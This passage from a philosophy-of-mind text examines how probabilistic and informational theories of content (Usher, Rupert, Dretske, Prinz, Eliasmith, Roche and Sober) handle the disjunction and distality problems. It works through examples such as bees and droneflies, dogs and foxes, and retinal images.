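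Artiga and Sebastián add that Usher makes content depend too much on how common things are, as if we could change the content of a frog's mental state by killing some bees. The bee example doesn't show this, because the tie on the first condition would remain even if there were a tenth as many bees. But the second condition does depend on how common things are. In the woman's case, suppose all the foxes moved away. Only dogs would then trigger DOG or FOX, so the probability of a dog would be 1 given either representation. DOG would no longer be a better sign of dogs than FOX, so it would lose its content. If a single sheep in the mist then triggered DOG, FOX would be the better sign of dogs.

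Usher has a possible reply. He notes that neuroscientists in practice estimate these probabilities in a neutral context, on the assumption that circumstances favouring one option or another balance out. In a neutral mix of animals, it would make no difference if the local foxes left. But the neutral mix would then have to be specified by something other than the woman's surroundings.

### Whether predators represent bee-looking things

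One could reply that B means bee-looking thing, rather than bee or dronefly. If B occurs whenever an insect looks enough like a bee from where the predator is, bee-looking things trigger it almost every time, against 60% for bees and 60% for droneflies. Usher may therefore have to accept this content, if he allows it as a candidate. It also explains the predator's behaviour reasonably well. The predator avoids insects with a certain look, which protects it because some of them sting. On this reading, when it passes up a dronefly it misses a meal but doesn't misrepresent anything.

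Artiga and Sebastián find this plausible at best for simple predators. People can think about bees, and not just about things that look like bees, even if most of the insects they take for bees are droneflies. They surely can, but this doesn't show that Usher's theory gives the wrong content for people. Someone who has the concept of a bee can usually tell the two insects apart by looking closely, since a bee has four wings and a fly has two. Suppose she doesn't always look closely, so she tokens BEE at 90% of bees and 50% of droneflies, and suppose droneflies are four times as common. About 69% of her BEE tokenings are then false, but BEE still passes the first condition for bees.

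A harder case is a person who can't tell bees from droneflies by any test. If we still think her concept is about bees, this is probably because she relies on other people to tell them apart. Usher could leave such concepts to a further theory, since he set out to explain primitive ones. He can't give that reply for someone who could tell the insects apart but whose BEE responds more readily to droneflies, perhaps because the local bees look unusual. On Usher's theory, her BEE can't mean bee, even though she could distinguish the two by looking carefully.

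The reply also raises the distality problem, even for simple predators. If a state can be about how an insect looks, we need a reason why it isn't about the image on the predator's retina.

### One representation for two colours

The eye has three types of cone cell, each of which responds to a broad range of wavelengths, so different mixtures of wavelengths can affect the cones in exactly the same way. If colours are ways of reflecting light, two surfaces can therefore have different colours, called metamers, that produce the same activity in the visual cortex. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that one state of the visual cortex responds to two metamers, C1 and C2, but very slightly more reliably to C1. They argue that the state should mean C1-or-C2. But if the state meets the second condition for C1, Usher's theory implies that it means C1 alone, so a creature with such eyes couldn't represent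 C2, even if C2 were the second most common colour around it.

For example, if the two colours have forward probabilities of 0.91 and 0.90, the figure for C1-or-C2 is an average of these, so it is lower than the figure for C1. The same arithmetic ruled out dog-or-fox, where we wanted that result. If the two colours tied exactly, C1, C2 and C1-or-C2 would all have the same forward probability, so none would beat the others and the state would have no content. The concept of the hiker who responds equally to two kinds of tree would also have no content.

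Usher might say that C1 and C2 aren't separate candidates, because no creature with three types of cone can distinguish them by sight in that light. That would give the visual state a sensible content. But the predator can't distinguish bees from droneflies either, so by the same reasoning B would mean bee-or-dronefly, and the predator would never be wrong to apply B to a dronefly.

Artiga and Sebastián also consider whether Usher could fix the theory by replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" in both conditions, a change based on Rupert's clause for terms that refer to two kinds. They give two reasons why this wouldn't be enough. First, the probabilities are often unequal in cases of real ambiguity, and Rupert's "roughly equal" would cover only small differences. Second, equal probabilities don't always indicate ambiguity. Usher's probabilities could be the same for the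 hiker, who has one concept for two kinds of tree, and the predator, which, on their view, has a concept of bees that it often misapplies.

Only bees sting, so mistaking a bee for a dronefly can hurt the predator in a way that the reverse mistake cannot. Artiga and Sebastián therefore suggest adding functions to the theory. This may be the right change, but Dretske's later theory already appealed to the consequences of a response and still had trouble with monarchs and viceroys.

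### Two representations of one path

The second condition causes the opposite problem, because it allows only one representation for each thing. Some developmental psychologists hold that infants keep track of an object passing behind a screen more easily if they hear it as well as see it. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both represent the object's path. But if the path is more probable given one network's activity than given the other's, the second condition implies that the other network doesn't represent it. Whether the brain has two representations of one path is an empirical question, so a theory of content shouldn't rule it out by definition. Allowing ties would help only if sight and hearing were exactly equally reliable.

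Comparing only representations that belong to the same sense would not be enough, because a similar problem arises within vision. Suppose the woman who lives among foxes learns to recognise poodles and acquires a representation, POODLE, that only poodles trigger. Every poodle is a dog, so the probability of a dog given POODLE is 1, while the probability given DOG is still only 0.21. DOG therefore fails the second condition and stops meaning dog because she has learned something about poodles. POODLE doesn't mean dog either, since poodles trigger it more reliably than dogs in general do, so she has no representation that means dog.

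One could reply that POODLE and DOG aren't rivals in the way that FOX and DOG are, since an animal can be both a poodle and a dog. But Usher can't say this without already knowing what the representations mean. He could instead say that two representations are rivals only if the same thing seldom triggers both at once, which depends only on what causes them. POODLE would then no longer count against DOG, and the visual and auditory networks could both represent the path. But dogs also trigger DOG and MAMMAL together, so DOG would no longer count against MAMMAL. The second condition would then fail to stop MAMMAL from meaning dog, and Usher's theory would lose its main advantage over Rupert's.

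## Whether a learning period or a first cause can reach distal objects

Dretske's 1981 theory excludes the fox because it came after the learning period, and Prinz's theory excludes it because no fox was there when R formed. This works because the fox and the dogs appeared on different occasions. A dog that the woman sees and the image it casts on her retina always appear on the same occasion, so a rule about time treats them alike. For a girl who learns about dogs by sight, the argument is:

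1. Every dog that caused R during the learning period did so by way of light and a retinal image.
2. So on each of those occasions, a retinal image was among the causes of R, along with the dog.
3. A learning period selects occasions. It doesn't select among the causes at work on a single occasion.
4. So the learning period can't, by itself, make R about dogs and not about their images.

The same argument applies to Prinz if we replace the learning period with the one occasion on which R formed. An incipient cause is "first" because it acted on the first occasion, so calling it "first" doesn't select a link in the causal chain. If Prinz meant the first link in the chain, R would refer to the dog's parents or to something earlier still.

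A more varied history changes the argument a little. If the girl sometimes heard barking behind a fence, R sometimes occurred with a dog but no retinal image of one, so R isn't perfectly correlated with retinal images. But her eardrums vibrated then, so every dog that caused R still did so through some kind of sensory stimulation. Dretske's answers to the distality problem rely on this variety.

### Doorbells and eardrums

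In his 1981 book, Dretske discusses a visitor who presses a button and rings a doorbell. By the xerox principle, the sound carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a blog post that quotes the book at length, distinguishes two questions: why we hear the bell rather than the button, which is further away, and why we hear it rather than our own eardrums, which are closer.

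Dretske answers the question about the button by distinguishing primary from secondary representation. When we hear the bell, our experience carries information about the button only because the button is linked to the bell. If the wires short-circuit and the bell rings at random, the experience still carries information about the bell but no longer about the button. The experience therefore represents the bell primarily and the button only secondarily. If the button were so rusty that it squeaked, we might hear it directly, whether or not it was connected to the bell.

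The distinction also seems to exclude a dog's parents. If somebody could build dogs in a laboratory, seeing a dog would no longer carry information about a dog's parents, but it would still carry information about the dog. This answer depends only on which information would remain if a link in the chain were broken, not on the girl's training.

However, the distinction gives the wrong result for the eardrum. Suppose a small device made the eardrum vibrate at random. Our experience would still carry information about the eardrum but no longer about the bell, so the bell would get only secondary representation. Dretske raises this problem and concedes that the distinction doesn't solve it.

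His first solution appeals to perceptual constancy. A dog looks much the same size and shape as it walks away, although its retinal image shrinks. Many different images produce the same experience, so the experience doesn't carry the information that any particular one of them is present. In an invented example, dogs cause R 100 times during the lessons, and they cast four kinds of image on the girl's retina, 25 times each. Afterwards R occurs another 100 times, 90 because of dogs and 10 because of foxes, with the same four kinds of image in the same proportions.

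| Possible content of R | Backward probability during the lessons | Backward probability afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dog | 1 | 0.90 |
| Image of one particular kind | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Image of any of the four kinds | 1 | 1 |

Dretske requires a probability of 1 during the learning period, so R can't mean an image of one particular kind, but it could mean an image of any of the four kinds. In a comment on *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, the philosopher Dan Ryder makes this objection. He argues that a disjunction of receptor patterns is as reliably linked to the representation as the distal object is, and more reliably once we allow for misrepresentation. When foxes cause R, for example, R becomes a less reliable sign of dogs but remains a perfect sign of an image of one of the four kinds.

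Dretske's way of choosing a single content may even favour the images. He selects the most specific information that a belief state carries about its object, such as "square" rather than "rectangle". During the lessons, an image of one of the four kinds carries the information that there is a dog, but the reverse isn't true, because the girl might have her eyes shut when a dog is there. By the same reasoning, the image is the more specific content. Dretske could reply that a fact about the image isn't a fact about the object, but only if he has already established that the object is the dog.

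He could also refuse to allow disjunctive contents. Ryder answers that some representations really are disjunctive, such as a concept of jade, and perhaps concepts of colours. A narrower rule against disjunctions of sensory stimuli would avoid these examples, but it would simply assume that content is distal. (Peter Schulte has since based a general solution on constancy, which Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, challenges.)

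Dretske's second solution is that beliefs don't indicate what caused them. The belief that Elmer died, for example, doesn't indicate whether the believer saw it happen, heard about it or read it in a newspaper. In a voltmeter, by contrast, the voltage can move the pointer only by way of a current, a magnetic field and a twisting force, so the pointer carries information about all of these as well. Dretske concludes that this is why voltmeters don't have beliefs.

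This adds more routes, but we can still list them, and the belief about Elmer is a perfect sign that one of them was in use. Dretske's best reason for preferring the distal object may be in his 1983 précis, where he notes that the sensory inputs behind a single cognitive response may share no physical property, only the information they carry. For example, a dog seen from behind, a bark and a wet nose have little in common except that they come from dogs.

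The girl's history helps somewhat. R came to respond to just these stimuli because dogs produced all of them, and we couldn't explain why the stimuli belong together without mentioning the dogs. But dogs produce similar stimuli partly because they share ancestors, and R isn't about those ancestors. Dretske could use the doorbell distinction to exclude the ancestors, and the two ideas together might then select the dog. However, he would also need to assume that a representation is about whatever explains why its triggers belong together, and the notion of a learning period doesn't supply that premise.

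### Animals that can learn new cues

By 1986, Dretske had added functions to his theory and given a new argument for distal content. He admits that the argument doesn't work for the simplest creatures. A bacterium that finds north with an inner magnet has only one way of detecting it, and Dretske sees no principled reason to say that its state indicates north rather than the local magnetic field.

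Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, defends the argument with the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. Both routes lead to the same inner state, which we can call SNAKE. Since either stimulus is enough to cause SNAKE, it would be arbitrary to say that SNAKE is about the image or about the rattle. It could still be about image-or-rattle. But the rat can also learn that a certain smell goes with rattlesnakes, and the smell then triggers SNAKE too. Dretske argues roughly as follows:

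1. SNAKE keeps the same function while the rat learns new cues.
2. At any one time, SNAKE indicates that some cue from a list is present, but the list changes as the rat learns.
3. So the function of SNAKE is not to indicate any of these lists.
4. The cues on every list are signs of a rattlesnake.
5. So the function of SNAKE is to indicate a rattlesnake.

Ryder denies the first premise. People who learn to distinguish mass from weight may have started with one concept that conflated them, so learning can change what a concept is about. The rat's need to avoid snakes stays the same, but this shows only that the concept SNAKE still serves that need, which it could do in many ways.

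He also objects that the longest of the lists stays the same throughout. Suppose the rat starts with sight and sound and later adds smell. Whenever SNAKE occurs, at any age, at least one of the three is present. The post suggests that some cues may drop off the list as others join it, but that wouldn't make the longest list a worse match, since SNAKE would still never occur without something on it. Ryder adds that we would need to distinguish such cases from ordinary correction, in which a creature stops responding to something that used to mislead it.

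If SNAKE indicates whatever is on the longest list, it can never be wrong, because whatever triggers it is on the list. But Dretske could reply that the longest list is an accident of where the rat lives, since with different experience it could have learned to associate snakes with almost any smell or sound. If we include every cue it could have learned, the list contains nearly every stimulus the rat can detect, and a state that indicated only that one of these was present would be nearly useless. This seems a good reason to doubt that SNAKE is about any list, though it doesn't yet show that SNAKE is about the snake.

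Similarly, Garson thinks Dretske was wrong to suggest that SNAKE has a changing content as well as a constant one. On his view, content follows function, and the species' only mechanism for producing SNAKE has the function of producing it in response to whatever stimuli the rat's capacity for association recruits, not in response to a particular finite list of stimuli.

But "whatever stimuli the capacity recruits" still describes sensory stimuli. It replaces the list with a general description, and SNAKE might be about those stimuli under that description. Garson could answer that the whole system has the function of detecting snakes, because detecting snakes kept the rat's ancestors alive. Dretske's argument starts from the same assumption, since he says what follows if we think of the system as having the function of detecting the distal object. But anyone unsure whether SNAKE is about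 snakes or stimuli will also be unsure which of the two the system has the function of detecting.

### The rat's past and its present capacity to learn

The 1986 argument involves learning, but it isn't obvious that the rat has to have learned anything. Two rats could have the same innate mechanisms, though only the older one has added the smell of snakes to its cues. The younger one hasn't learned any new cues yet, but it could. If SNAKE is about snakes because its list of cues is open-ended, then it is about snakes in both rats, regardless of what the older one has learned.

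Suppose an injury destroys the older rat's ability to learn. If content depends on the rat's present ability to learn, SNAKE now has a fixed list of triggers, and Dretske's reason for saying that it is about snakes no longer applies. But it would be strange if the injury changed what the rat represents when it sees a snake. If content depends on past learning, the injury doesn't change it, but the rat learned only a finite list of cues, and Ryder can say that SNAKE is about that list.

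Garson can avoid this dilemma because he ties content to functions that come from natural selection. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, and the injured rat's mechanism can likewise keep its function. But then the relevant history is that of the species. This may be enough for snakes, which have long been a danger to kangaroo rats. It is less clear how it would help with R, since the woman probably has no mechanism that evolved for detecting dogs. She has a general ability to learn, and Dretske would have to explain why that ability recruited R to detect dogs rather than their effects on her senses.

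Dan Lloyd tried to do without learning. According to Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, Lloyd's closest predecessor is Dretske's 1986 paper, but Lloyd keeps only the idea of several input channels. His example is Squint, an imaginary device that needs to move towards light. It has two light detectors with overlapping fields of view, and it moves only when both fire at once. Each detector sometimes fires by mistake, but if each did so independently on 1% of occasions, both would do so on only 0.01%. Lloyd says that Squint's inner signal represents the single event that would set off both detectors and is most probable given the signal. That event is a light in the region where the fields overlap.

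Squint's signal therefore represents something outside the device, although Squint has never learned anything. But the signal is an even better sign of the two detectors firing together, since it never occurs without that joint firing. Lloyd excludes the joint firing by allowing only natural events, not arbitrary combinations, as objects of representation. So he too must restrict the candidates, much as Dretske needs a reason to ignore lists of stimuli. Aizawa argues that Lloyd's conditions are too weak and lead to the wrong contents. Still, if several channels help with the distality problem, they seem to help whether the creature learned to use them or was built with them.

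### Whether Prinz's tests exclude the retina

Suppose that the dog that caused R to form cast a certain kind of image, a D-image, on the girl's retina. The D-image also caused R to form, and D-images would cause R in nearby possible worlds. So D-images satisfy both of Prinz's conditions, just as dogs do. Artiga makes a similar point about monarch-looking things, which seem to satisfy both conditions for John's monarch concept.

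Prinz's test for concepts of kinds looks more promising, but it doesn't rule out that R is about D-images. The test is whether dogs would still cause R if they looked different. Suppose dogs were green and had long necks, so that they didn't cast D-images. If they still caused R, then dogs can cause R without D-images. But a statue in that world that looked like one of our dogs would still cast a D-image, which would presumably still cause R. Prinz doesn't require a concept's content to be its only cause.

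The test gives no useful answer when applied directly to D-images. Applying it means asking whether D-images would still cause R if they looked different. Nobody sees her own retina, so "looked different" would have to mean something like "had a different shape or colour", and an image with a different shape or colour wouldn't be a D-image.

It does give an answer for a broader candidate, the images that dogs cast, whatever their shape. If green dogs caused R by sight, they would do so by casting images, which would also be images that dogs cast. So whenever dogs pass the test for kinds, the images they cast pass it too. Prinz could insist that we describe images without mentioning dogs, but he would need a reason that didn't assume that R is about dogs.

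Artiga's repaired version of the tests doesn't help either. It depends on whether Xs still cause the concept in the nearest worlds where they are not Ys. This condition makes sense for monarchs and butterflies, since one insect can be both. But no dog is a retinal image, so the nearest world where the two are distinct is the actual one. Dogs and retinal images both cause R in the actual world, so the test implies both that R represents dogs and not images and that it represents images and not dogs.

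The test also gives the wrong answer for people who can't recognise unfamiliar-looking dogs. Suppose the woman knows dogs only by sight and would take them for sheep if they had hooves and woolly coats. Dogs that looked like that wouldn't cause R, so according to Prinz's tests R is a concept of an appearance, and she was right about the fox at dusk if it looked enough like a dog. We would normally say that she has a concept of dogs but would fail to recognise some of them. On this test, a limit on what she can recognise counts as a limit on what she can think about. If R is about an appearance, we also still need to know whether that appearance is a property of the animal or a pattern on her retina.

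The first cause of R doesn't help Prinz here, because the dog and its image were both present when R formed. Only the tests, which concern what would happen if dogs looked different, can distinguish them. As with the green monarchs, Prinz might appeal to the woman's readiness to learn new ways of recognising dogs, for example after hearing a woolly one bark. But the content of R would then depend on that readiness, much as the content of SNAKE does in Dretske's 1986 argument. She could have had it on the day R formed and could lose it after thirty years of living with dogs.

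## Whether probabilities can pick out distal objects

A learning period can't separate a dog from its retinal image, because both are present on the same occasions. Rupert and Usher instead compare how reliably different things trigger R. A dog and its image may differ in this, since dogs sometimes cast a poor image and foxes sometimes cast one just like a dog's. But forward probabilities favour the image. Backward probabilities can favour the dog, but they bring back the disjunction problem.

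### Forward probability favours the image

Suppose that 90% of dogs produce a certain pattern, p, on the woman's retina, and that the other 10% produce some other pattern. R follows p with probability 0.95 and follows any other pattern with probability 0.05. Suppose also that the retinal pattern screens off the dog from R. This means that once we hold the pattern fixed, the presence of a dog makes no difference to the probability of R, as we would expect if dogs can affect R only by way of the retina. The probability of R given a dog is then

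0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

The forward probability is 0.86 for dogs and 0.95 for p, so a theorist who assigns content by the highest forward probability has to say that R is about p.

The result doesn't depend on these figures. Take any list of retinal patterns, p₁, p₂ and so on, exactly one of which occurs each time. If the pattern screens off the dog, then

P(R given dog) = P(p₁ given dog) × P(R given p₁) + P(p₂ given dog) × P(R given p₂) + …

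The probabilities of the patterns given a dog add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the probabilities of R given each pattern. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one pattern triggers R at least as reliably as dogs do. Dogs are as reliable as the most reliable pattern if every dog produces that pattern or another equally reliable one.

Rupert calculates success rates only over the occasions on which some term occurred, but the same reasoning applies to those occasions. Usher's first condition also compares forward probabilities, so dogs fail it, and they would fail it even if the probabilities were equal. His second condition doesn't help, because whatever R means must meet both conditions. The second condition might stop R from meaning p, but R would then have no content.

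The proof depends on screening off, which is doubtful if the woman can hear as well as see. A bark can affect R without affecting her retina, so we have to consider everything that reaches her senses together. Sebastián and Artiga faced a similar problem with a visual state that represents red moving objects and depends on two earlier brain states, one for red and one for motion. They first argued that the final state carries at least as much information about the motion state as about red moving objects. Ryder replied that this is false if plenty of moving things aren't red, because the motion state then often occurs without the final one. But the red and motion states together do trigger the final state more reliably than red moving objects do, and Sebastián and Artiga accepted this correction. Similarly, dogs may trigger R more reliably than any single look or sound does, but not more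 reliably than the best combination of looks and sounds.

### Backward probability can favour the dog

Suppose that the woman has had 2,000 encounters, half of them with dogs, and that only dogs produce p. The probability of R given each pattern is the same as before.

| What happened | Occasions | Occasions on which R occurred |
|---|---:|---:|
| A dog produced p | 900 | 855 |
| A dog produced another pattern | 100 | 5 |
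| Something else produced another pattern | 1,000 | 50 |

R occurred 910 times. A dog was present on 860 of these occasions (94.5%) and p on 855 (94.0%), so a dog is more probable given R than p is. This is because R occurred five times with a dog but without p, and never with p but without a dog.

This lead is very small. A fox that produced p would usually add a tokening to p's total and none to the dog's, so six such foxes would be enough, on average, to put p ahead. The more often foxes fool the woman by looking just like dogs, the stronger the case that R is about the image.

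The dog does much better if dogs cast many different images. Suppose that p is a group of ten equally common patterns. Each one is then present at only 9.4% of R's tokenings, against 94.5% for the dog. In a comment on Sebastián and Artiga's paper, Rosa Cao argues that when many different stimuli lead to one perceptual state, the state can correlate better with the object than with any earlier stage of processing. She is right about backward probabilities, but the forward ones don't change, because each of the ten patterns still triggers R 95% of the time. Sebastián and Artiga also reply that we can treat the earlier stages as a single disjunctive candidate, as Ryder did in his objection to Dretske. Taken together, the ten patterns have the same figures as p in the table, so six foxes could again put them ahead of the dog.

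Backward probability also can't exclude foxes. If foxes caused 25 of the 50 tokenings that occurred without a dog, a dog-or-fox was present at 885 of the 910 tokenings, or 97%. Every dog is a dog-or-fox, so the broader candidate can never score lower than the narrower one, and "dog or anything else" scores 100%.

### The hard problem

Roche and Sober ask whether a theorist can avoid both faults by using probabilities in some other way, or by combining them. They call this question the hard problem. It concerns purely probabilistic causal theories, which determine a belief's content using only a set of possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with the belief.

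Their tests are easy to pass, because a theory solves a problem if it selects the dog and nothing else on even one possible assignment of probabilities. For the disjunction problem, they assume that R means dog, fox or dog-or-fox, that nothing is both a dog and a fox, and that R sometimes occurs with each. For the distality problem, they assume a causal chain that runs from an earlier cause, such as the dog's parents, to the dog, then to an image, and then to R. Each link raises the probability of the later ones and screens them off from the earlier ones. To solve the hard problem, a theory has to pass both tests, but it may use a different assignment for each.

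They start with eight theories.

| R means S if and only if | Solves the disjunction problem | Solves the distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| P(S given R) is 1 | No | No |
| P(R given S) is 1 | Yes | No |
| R makes S more probable | Yes | No |
| S makes R more probable | Yes | No |
| P(S given R) is higher than for any rival of S | No | Yes |
| P(R given S) is higher than for any rival of S | Yes | No |
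| R raises the probability of S more than that of any rival | Yes | No |
| S raises the probability of R more than any rival does | Yes | No |

Dretske's 1981 theory resembles the one in the top row, but it requires a probability of 1 only during the learning period. Rupert's theory, without its restriction to natural kinds, is the one that selects the highest P(R given S), and Usher's first condition belongs in the same row. Roche and Sober note that their proof still applies when Usher's second condition is added. So Rupert's and Usher's theories can both exclude foxes, but neither can exclude images without some further restriction.

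Theories that require only an increase in probability fail the distality test for a different reason. R makes a dog more probable, but it also makes the image and the dog's parents more probable, so R would mean all of them. Selecting the candidate whose probability R raises most doesn't help. In the example with 2,000 encounters, R raises the probability of a dog from 0.50 to 0.945 and that of p from 0.45 to 0.940, so p gains more even though a dog is still slightly more probable.

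Only the theory that selects the highest backward probability passes the distality test. Roche and Sober show this with a constructed case in which, given the belief, the middle link has a probability of 0.68, the earlier cause 0.64 and the later one 0.63. They call passing such a weak test a minor victory, since real-life probabilities may be nothing like these.

They then form 240 hybrids. In 120 of them, R means S if S meets all of two or more of the conditions in the table, and in the other 120, S has to meet at least one of them. (The third and fourth rows are equivalent, so they count as one theory. The last row also seems equivalent to the one for the highest P(R given S), since subtracting P(R) from every score leaves the order unchanged. There would then be only 114 different hybrids, but this doesn't affect the result.)

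None of the hybrids solves the hard problem. A hybrid that leaves out the highest backward probability, the only condition that can favour the dog over its image, fails the distality test because the image meets its requirements whenever the dog does. A hybrid that requires the highest backward probability along with something else can never select the dog, because dog-or-fox has a higher one. And if having the highest backward probability is one of several ways to qualify, dog-or-fox qualifies, as it does when the condition is used alone.

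### Three responses to the hard problem

One response is to weaken each theory by treating its condition as only sufficient or only necessary for S to be R's content. If the condition is only sufficient, the theorist can't exclude any candidate, because one that fails the condition might still be the content. If it is only necessary, the theorist can exclude candidates that fail it, and if just one of the three is left, that one must be the content. But Roche and Sober find that the theories pass and fail the same tests as before.

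Another response is to use a better measure of how closely R and S go together. When Fodor wrote that R correlates better with dog-or-fox than with dog, he meant that the conditional probability is higher, but correlation in the statistical sense also depends on how probable something is in general. Something with a probability of 0.999 in general and 0.990 given R correlates negatively with R, even though it nearly always accompanies R. The usual correlation coefficient can be higher for dog than for dog-or-fox, so it solves the disjunction problem. But Roche and Sober prove that the coefficient is always higher for the image than for the dog. In the example with 2,000 encounters, it is 0.90 for p and 0.81 for dogs.

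Mutual information in the engineers' sense, which is an average over all the possible outcomes, doesn't help them either. They suggest using it to decide which question R answers, such as whether there is a dog or whether there is an image of a certain kind, and then selecting the answer whose probability R raises by the largest factor. This fails because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. If the dog affects R only through the image, R can't share more information with the dog than with the image. In the example, R's presence or absence shares 0.56 bits with the presence or absence of a dog and 0.71 bits with that of p.

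The response that Roche and Sober find promising is to measure R's support for a candidate differently. Their proofs cover many measures, including any that obeys this rule: if R is more probable given S than given S*, and less probable without S than without S*, then R supports S more than it supports S*. Both conditions hold when S is the image and S* is the dog. But some measures break the rule, and Roche and Sober try one that subtracts the square of the ordinary probability of S from the square of the probability of S given R. The theory that selects the candidate with the highest score on this measure passes both tests.

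This isn't much of a solution, as they admit. They can't say why a theorist should square the probabilities instead of cubing them. The measure also works only for some assignments of probabilities, and it fails in the example with 2,000 encounters, where it favours p by 0.68 to 0.64. Worse, it never favours dog over dog-or-fox when dogs and foxes both raise the probability of R, as they surely do in most cases where someone mistakes foxes for dogs. Suppose that 86 of 100 dogs trigger R, 40 of 100 foxes do, and 800 other animals never do. The measure gives dogs 0.46 and dogs-or-foxes 0.96. Forward probabilities favour dogs here, since R follows 86% of dogs but only 63% of dogs and foxes together.

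The squared measure does show that no general proof rules out every purely probabilistic theory. Roche and Sober compare the search for a better one to a research programme in biology, which nobody should abandon just because it hasn't yet solved some problem. The comparison seems fair, but it doesn't help the theories Rupert and Usher proposed.

### Faces and the thalamus

Artiga and Sebastián had already raised the distality objection against Rupert, Usher and Eliasmith. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Suppose that a network there fires strongly when a face is in view, and that a face is the thing most likely to be present when it fires. This seems to be good evidence that the network represents faces. But signals from the eye reach the network through the thalamus, where some neurons are also active whenever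 a face is in view. The network's activity will normally depend more closely on those neurons than on faces, so these theories imply that it represents activity in the thalamus.

They call this the wrong distality attribution problem, to distinguish it from indeterminacy. A cruder theory might imply that the network represents everything it makes more probable, including faces, light and the person's being awake. Usher's theory narrows the candidates to one, but the wrong one.

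In the example, the rival to faces has to be a particular pattern of activity in the thalamus that faces tend to produce and trees don't. Neurons there that are active whenever there is a face will also be active when there is a tree, so their activity alone doesn't make it very likely that the face network will fire. Roche and Sober point out that Artiga and Sebastián don't prove that the network depends more closely on such a pattern than on faces. The averaging proof shows this for forward probabilities but not for backward ones, which can be higher for the face if faces produce enough different patterns.

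Artiga and Sebastián argue that excluding brain states wouldn't be enough, because the network might still represent things that look like faces rather than faces. A defender of Usher could insist that if the network represents faces, it must correlate better with faces than with things that look like them. Artiga and Sebastián doubt this because we usually recognise a face by how it looks, recognise how it looks by detecting certain features, and so on. At each step, the network is likely to correlate at least as well with the nearer cause as with the more distant one.

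### Natural kinds

Rupert allows only natural kinds as candidates for what R represents, which gives him a reply that Roche and Sober's result doesn't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be his only available reply. Whenever a dog causes R, the image it casts causes R too, so the entry concludes that dogs can't have a higher success rate than their images do. But Rupert can say that images aren't a natural kind, in which case his theory automatically excludes them.

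The entry's argument is sound for the most effective pattern, but not for dog images as a whole. Suppose that 90% of dogs cast a clear image, which triggers R 95% of the time, and that the other 10% cast a blurred one, which triggers it 40% of the time. Dogs then trigger R about 90% of the time. If foxes at dusk cast many blurred images of the same type, the rate for clear and blurred images together could easily fall below 60%. Dogs would then have a higher rate than this broad class of images, though still a lower rate than clear images alone.

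This makes Rupert's reply better than it first appears. Broad classes of sensory activity, such as activity in the retina, are probably natural kinds on his definition, since biologists study them. But like the heart, they help to cause many different terms, so their success rate for R is low. The averaging proof shows only that some very specific pattern does at least as well as dogs, and that pattern may be of no use to any science.

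Artiga and Sebastián think the reply leads to a dilemma. If light or certain neural states in early vision are natural kinds, the distality problem remains. If they aren't, Rupert's theory rules out thoughts about them, which people sometimes have. Artiga and Sebastián expect Rupert to face the first difficulty, given how broadly he defines natural kinds.

Rupert can probably deal with the second difficulty. A scientist who thinks about early vision has intentions about what her term applies to, so BT1 doesn't cover it, though some further principle might. The first difficulty is more serious, especially for causes inside the brain. Neuroscientists may not be interested in the exact image that a collie casts at ten metres, but they are interested in a population of neurons that drives the face network and little else. If activity in that population counts as a natural kind, it may have a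 higher success rate than faces do. Nearly equal rates wouldn't help Rupert much, because his clause for terms with more than one referent would then make the term refer to both faces and the neural activity.

Usher also restricts the candidates. Ryder, in his comment on Sebastián and Artiga, reports that Usher allows only objects or substances to be represented, which excludes things like a glimpse of a dog in the dark. According to Cao, Usher intends his comparisons to cover only a set of distal candidates chosen in advance, so inner states never compete with them. If so, Usher avoids the distality problem only by assuming that R represents a distal object. The probabilities determine which one, but nothing in the theory explains why R represents something distal at all.

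Ryder objects more generally to such restrictions. We represent many categories that no science recognises, such as furniture. And if a theorist limits the candidates to categories that seem natural to us, we still need to know why they seem natural, which presumably depends partly on how we represent the world. Rupert's appeal to the sciences is less arbitrary than an appeal to intuition, but it doesn't explain what makes a child's representation refer to a biological category rather than to the patterns that trigger it.

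### Eliasmith's rule against internal states

A theorist could also exclude proximal causes directly. Eliasmith (2000) admits in *How Neurons Mean* that choosing the causes with the highest statistical dependence leads to "a kind of solipsism", because a neural state probably depends most on another neural state that feeds into it.

Eliasmith's theory requires that energy pass between a state and its referent. This prevents one person's brain state from representing another's. When two people look at the same cat, the state of one person's brain may depend more closely on the state of the other's than on the cat, but no energy passes between the two brains. Energy does pass from one part of a brain to another, so Eliasmith adds that the referent must not fall under the computational description of the system, meaning the account of how its neurons represent and transform signals.

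Eliasmith illustrates the rule with someone reaching for a pen. Part of her nervous system predicts the signals that her arm will send back, so that she can adjust the movement before they arrive. The state that makes this prediction depends most closely on those internal signals. But the brain's own computation links the state to the signals, so the rule excludes them, and the state represents the position of the arm. He allows one exception. If someone watches a live scan of her own brain and thinks about a neural state she sees on the screen, her thought can be about that state, because no internal computation accounts for the connection.

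Eliasmith makes the rule seem less ad hoc in a later paper, *Neurosemantics and Categories* (2005), where he calls the problem "rather artificial". He argues that a theory of representation describes how a system, which he takes to be the whole nervous system, is related to what it represents, so we should look for the referent outside that system.

Sebastián and Artiga object that the rule is circular. Many theorists define computations as operations on representations. We would then have to know that two brain states are representations, and what they represent, to find out whether they are computationally related, but this is what the theory is meant to tell us. The objection is weaker against the 2005 version, since an anatomist can find the edge of the nervous system without knowing what anything in it represents. But a purely anatomical rule would also exclude the brain state on the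 screen, which Eliasmith wanted to allow.

They also object that the rule excludes too much. On some theories of consciousness, a person consciously sees red only if one state of her brain represents another state that represents red. These theories may be wrong, but researchers should find that out by studying the brain. If the two states are computationally related, Eliasmith's rule makes such theories false by definition.

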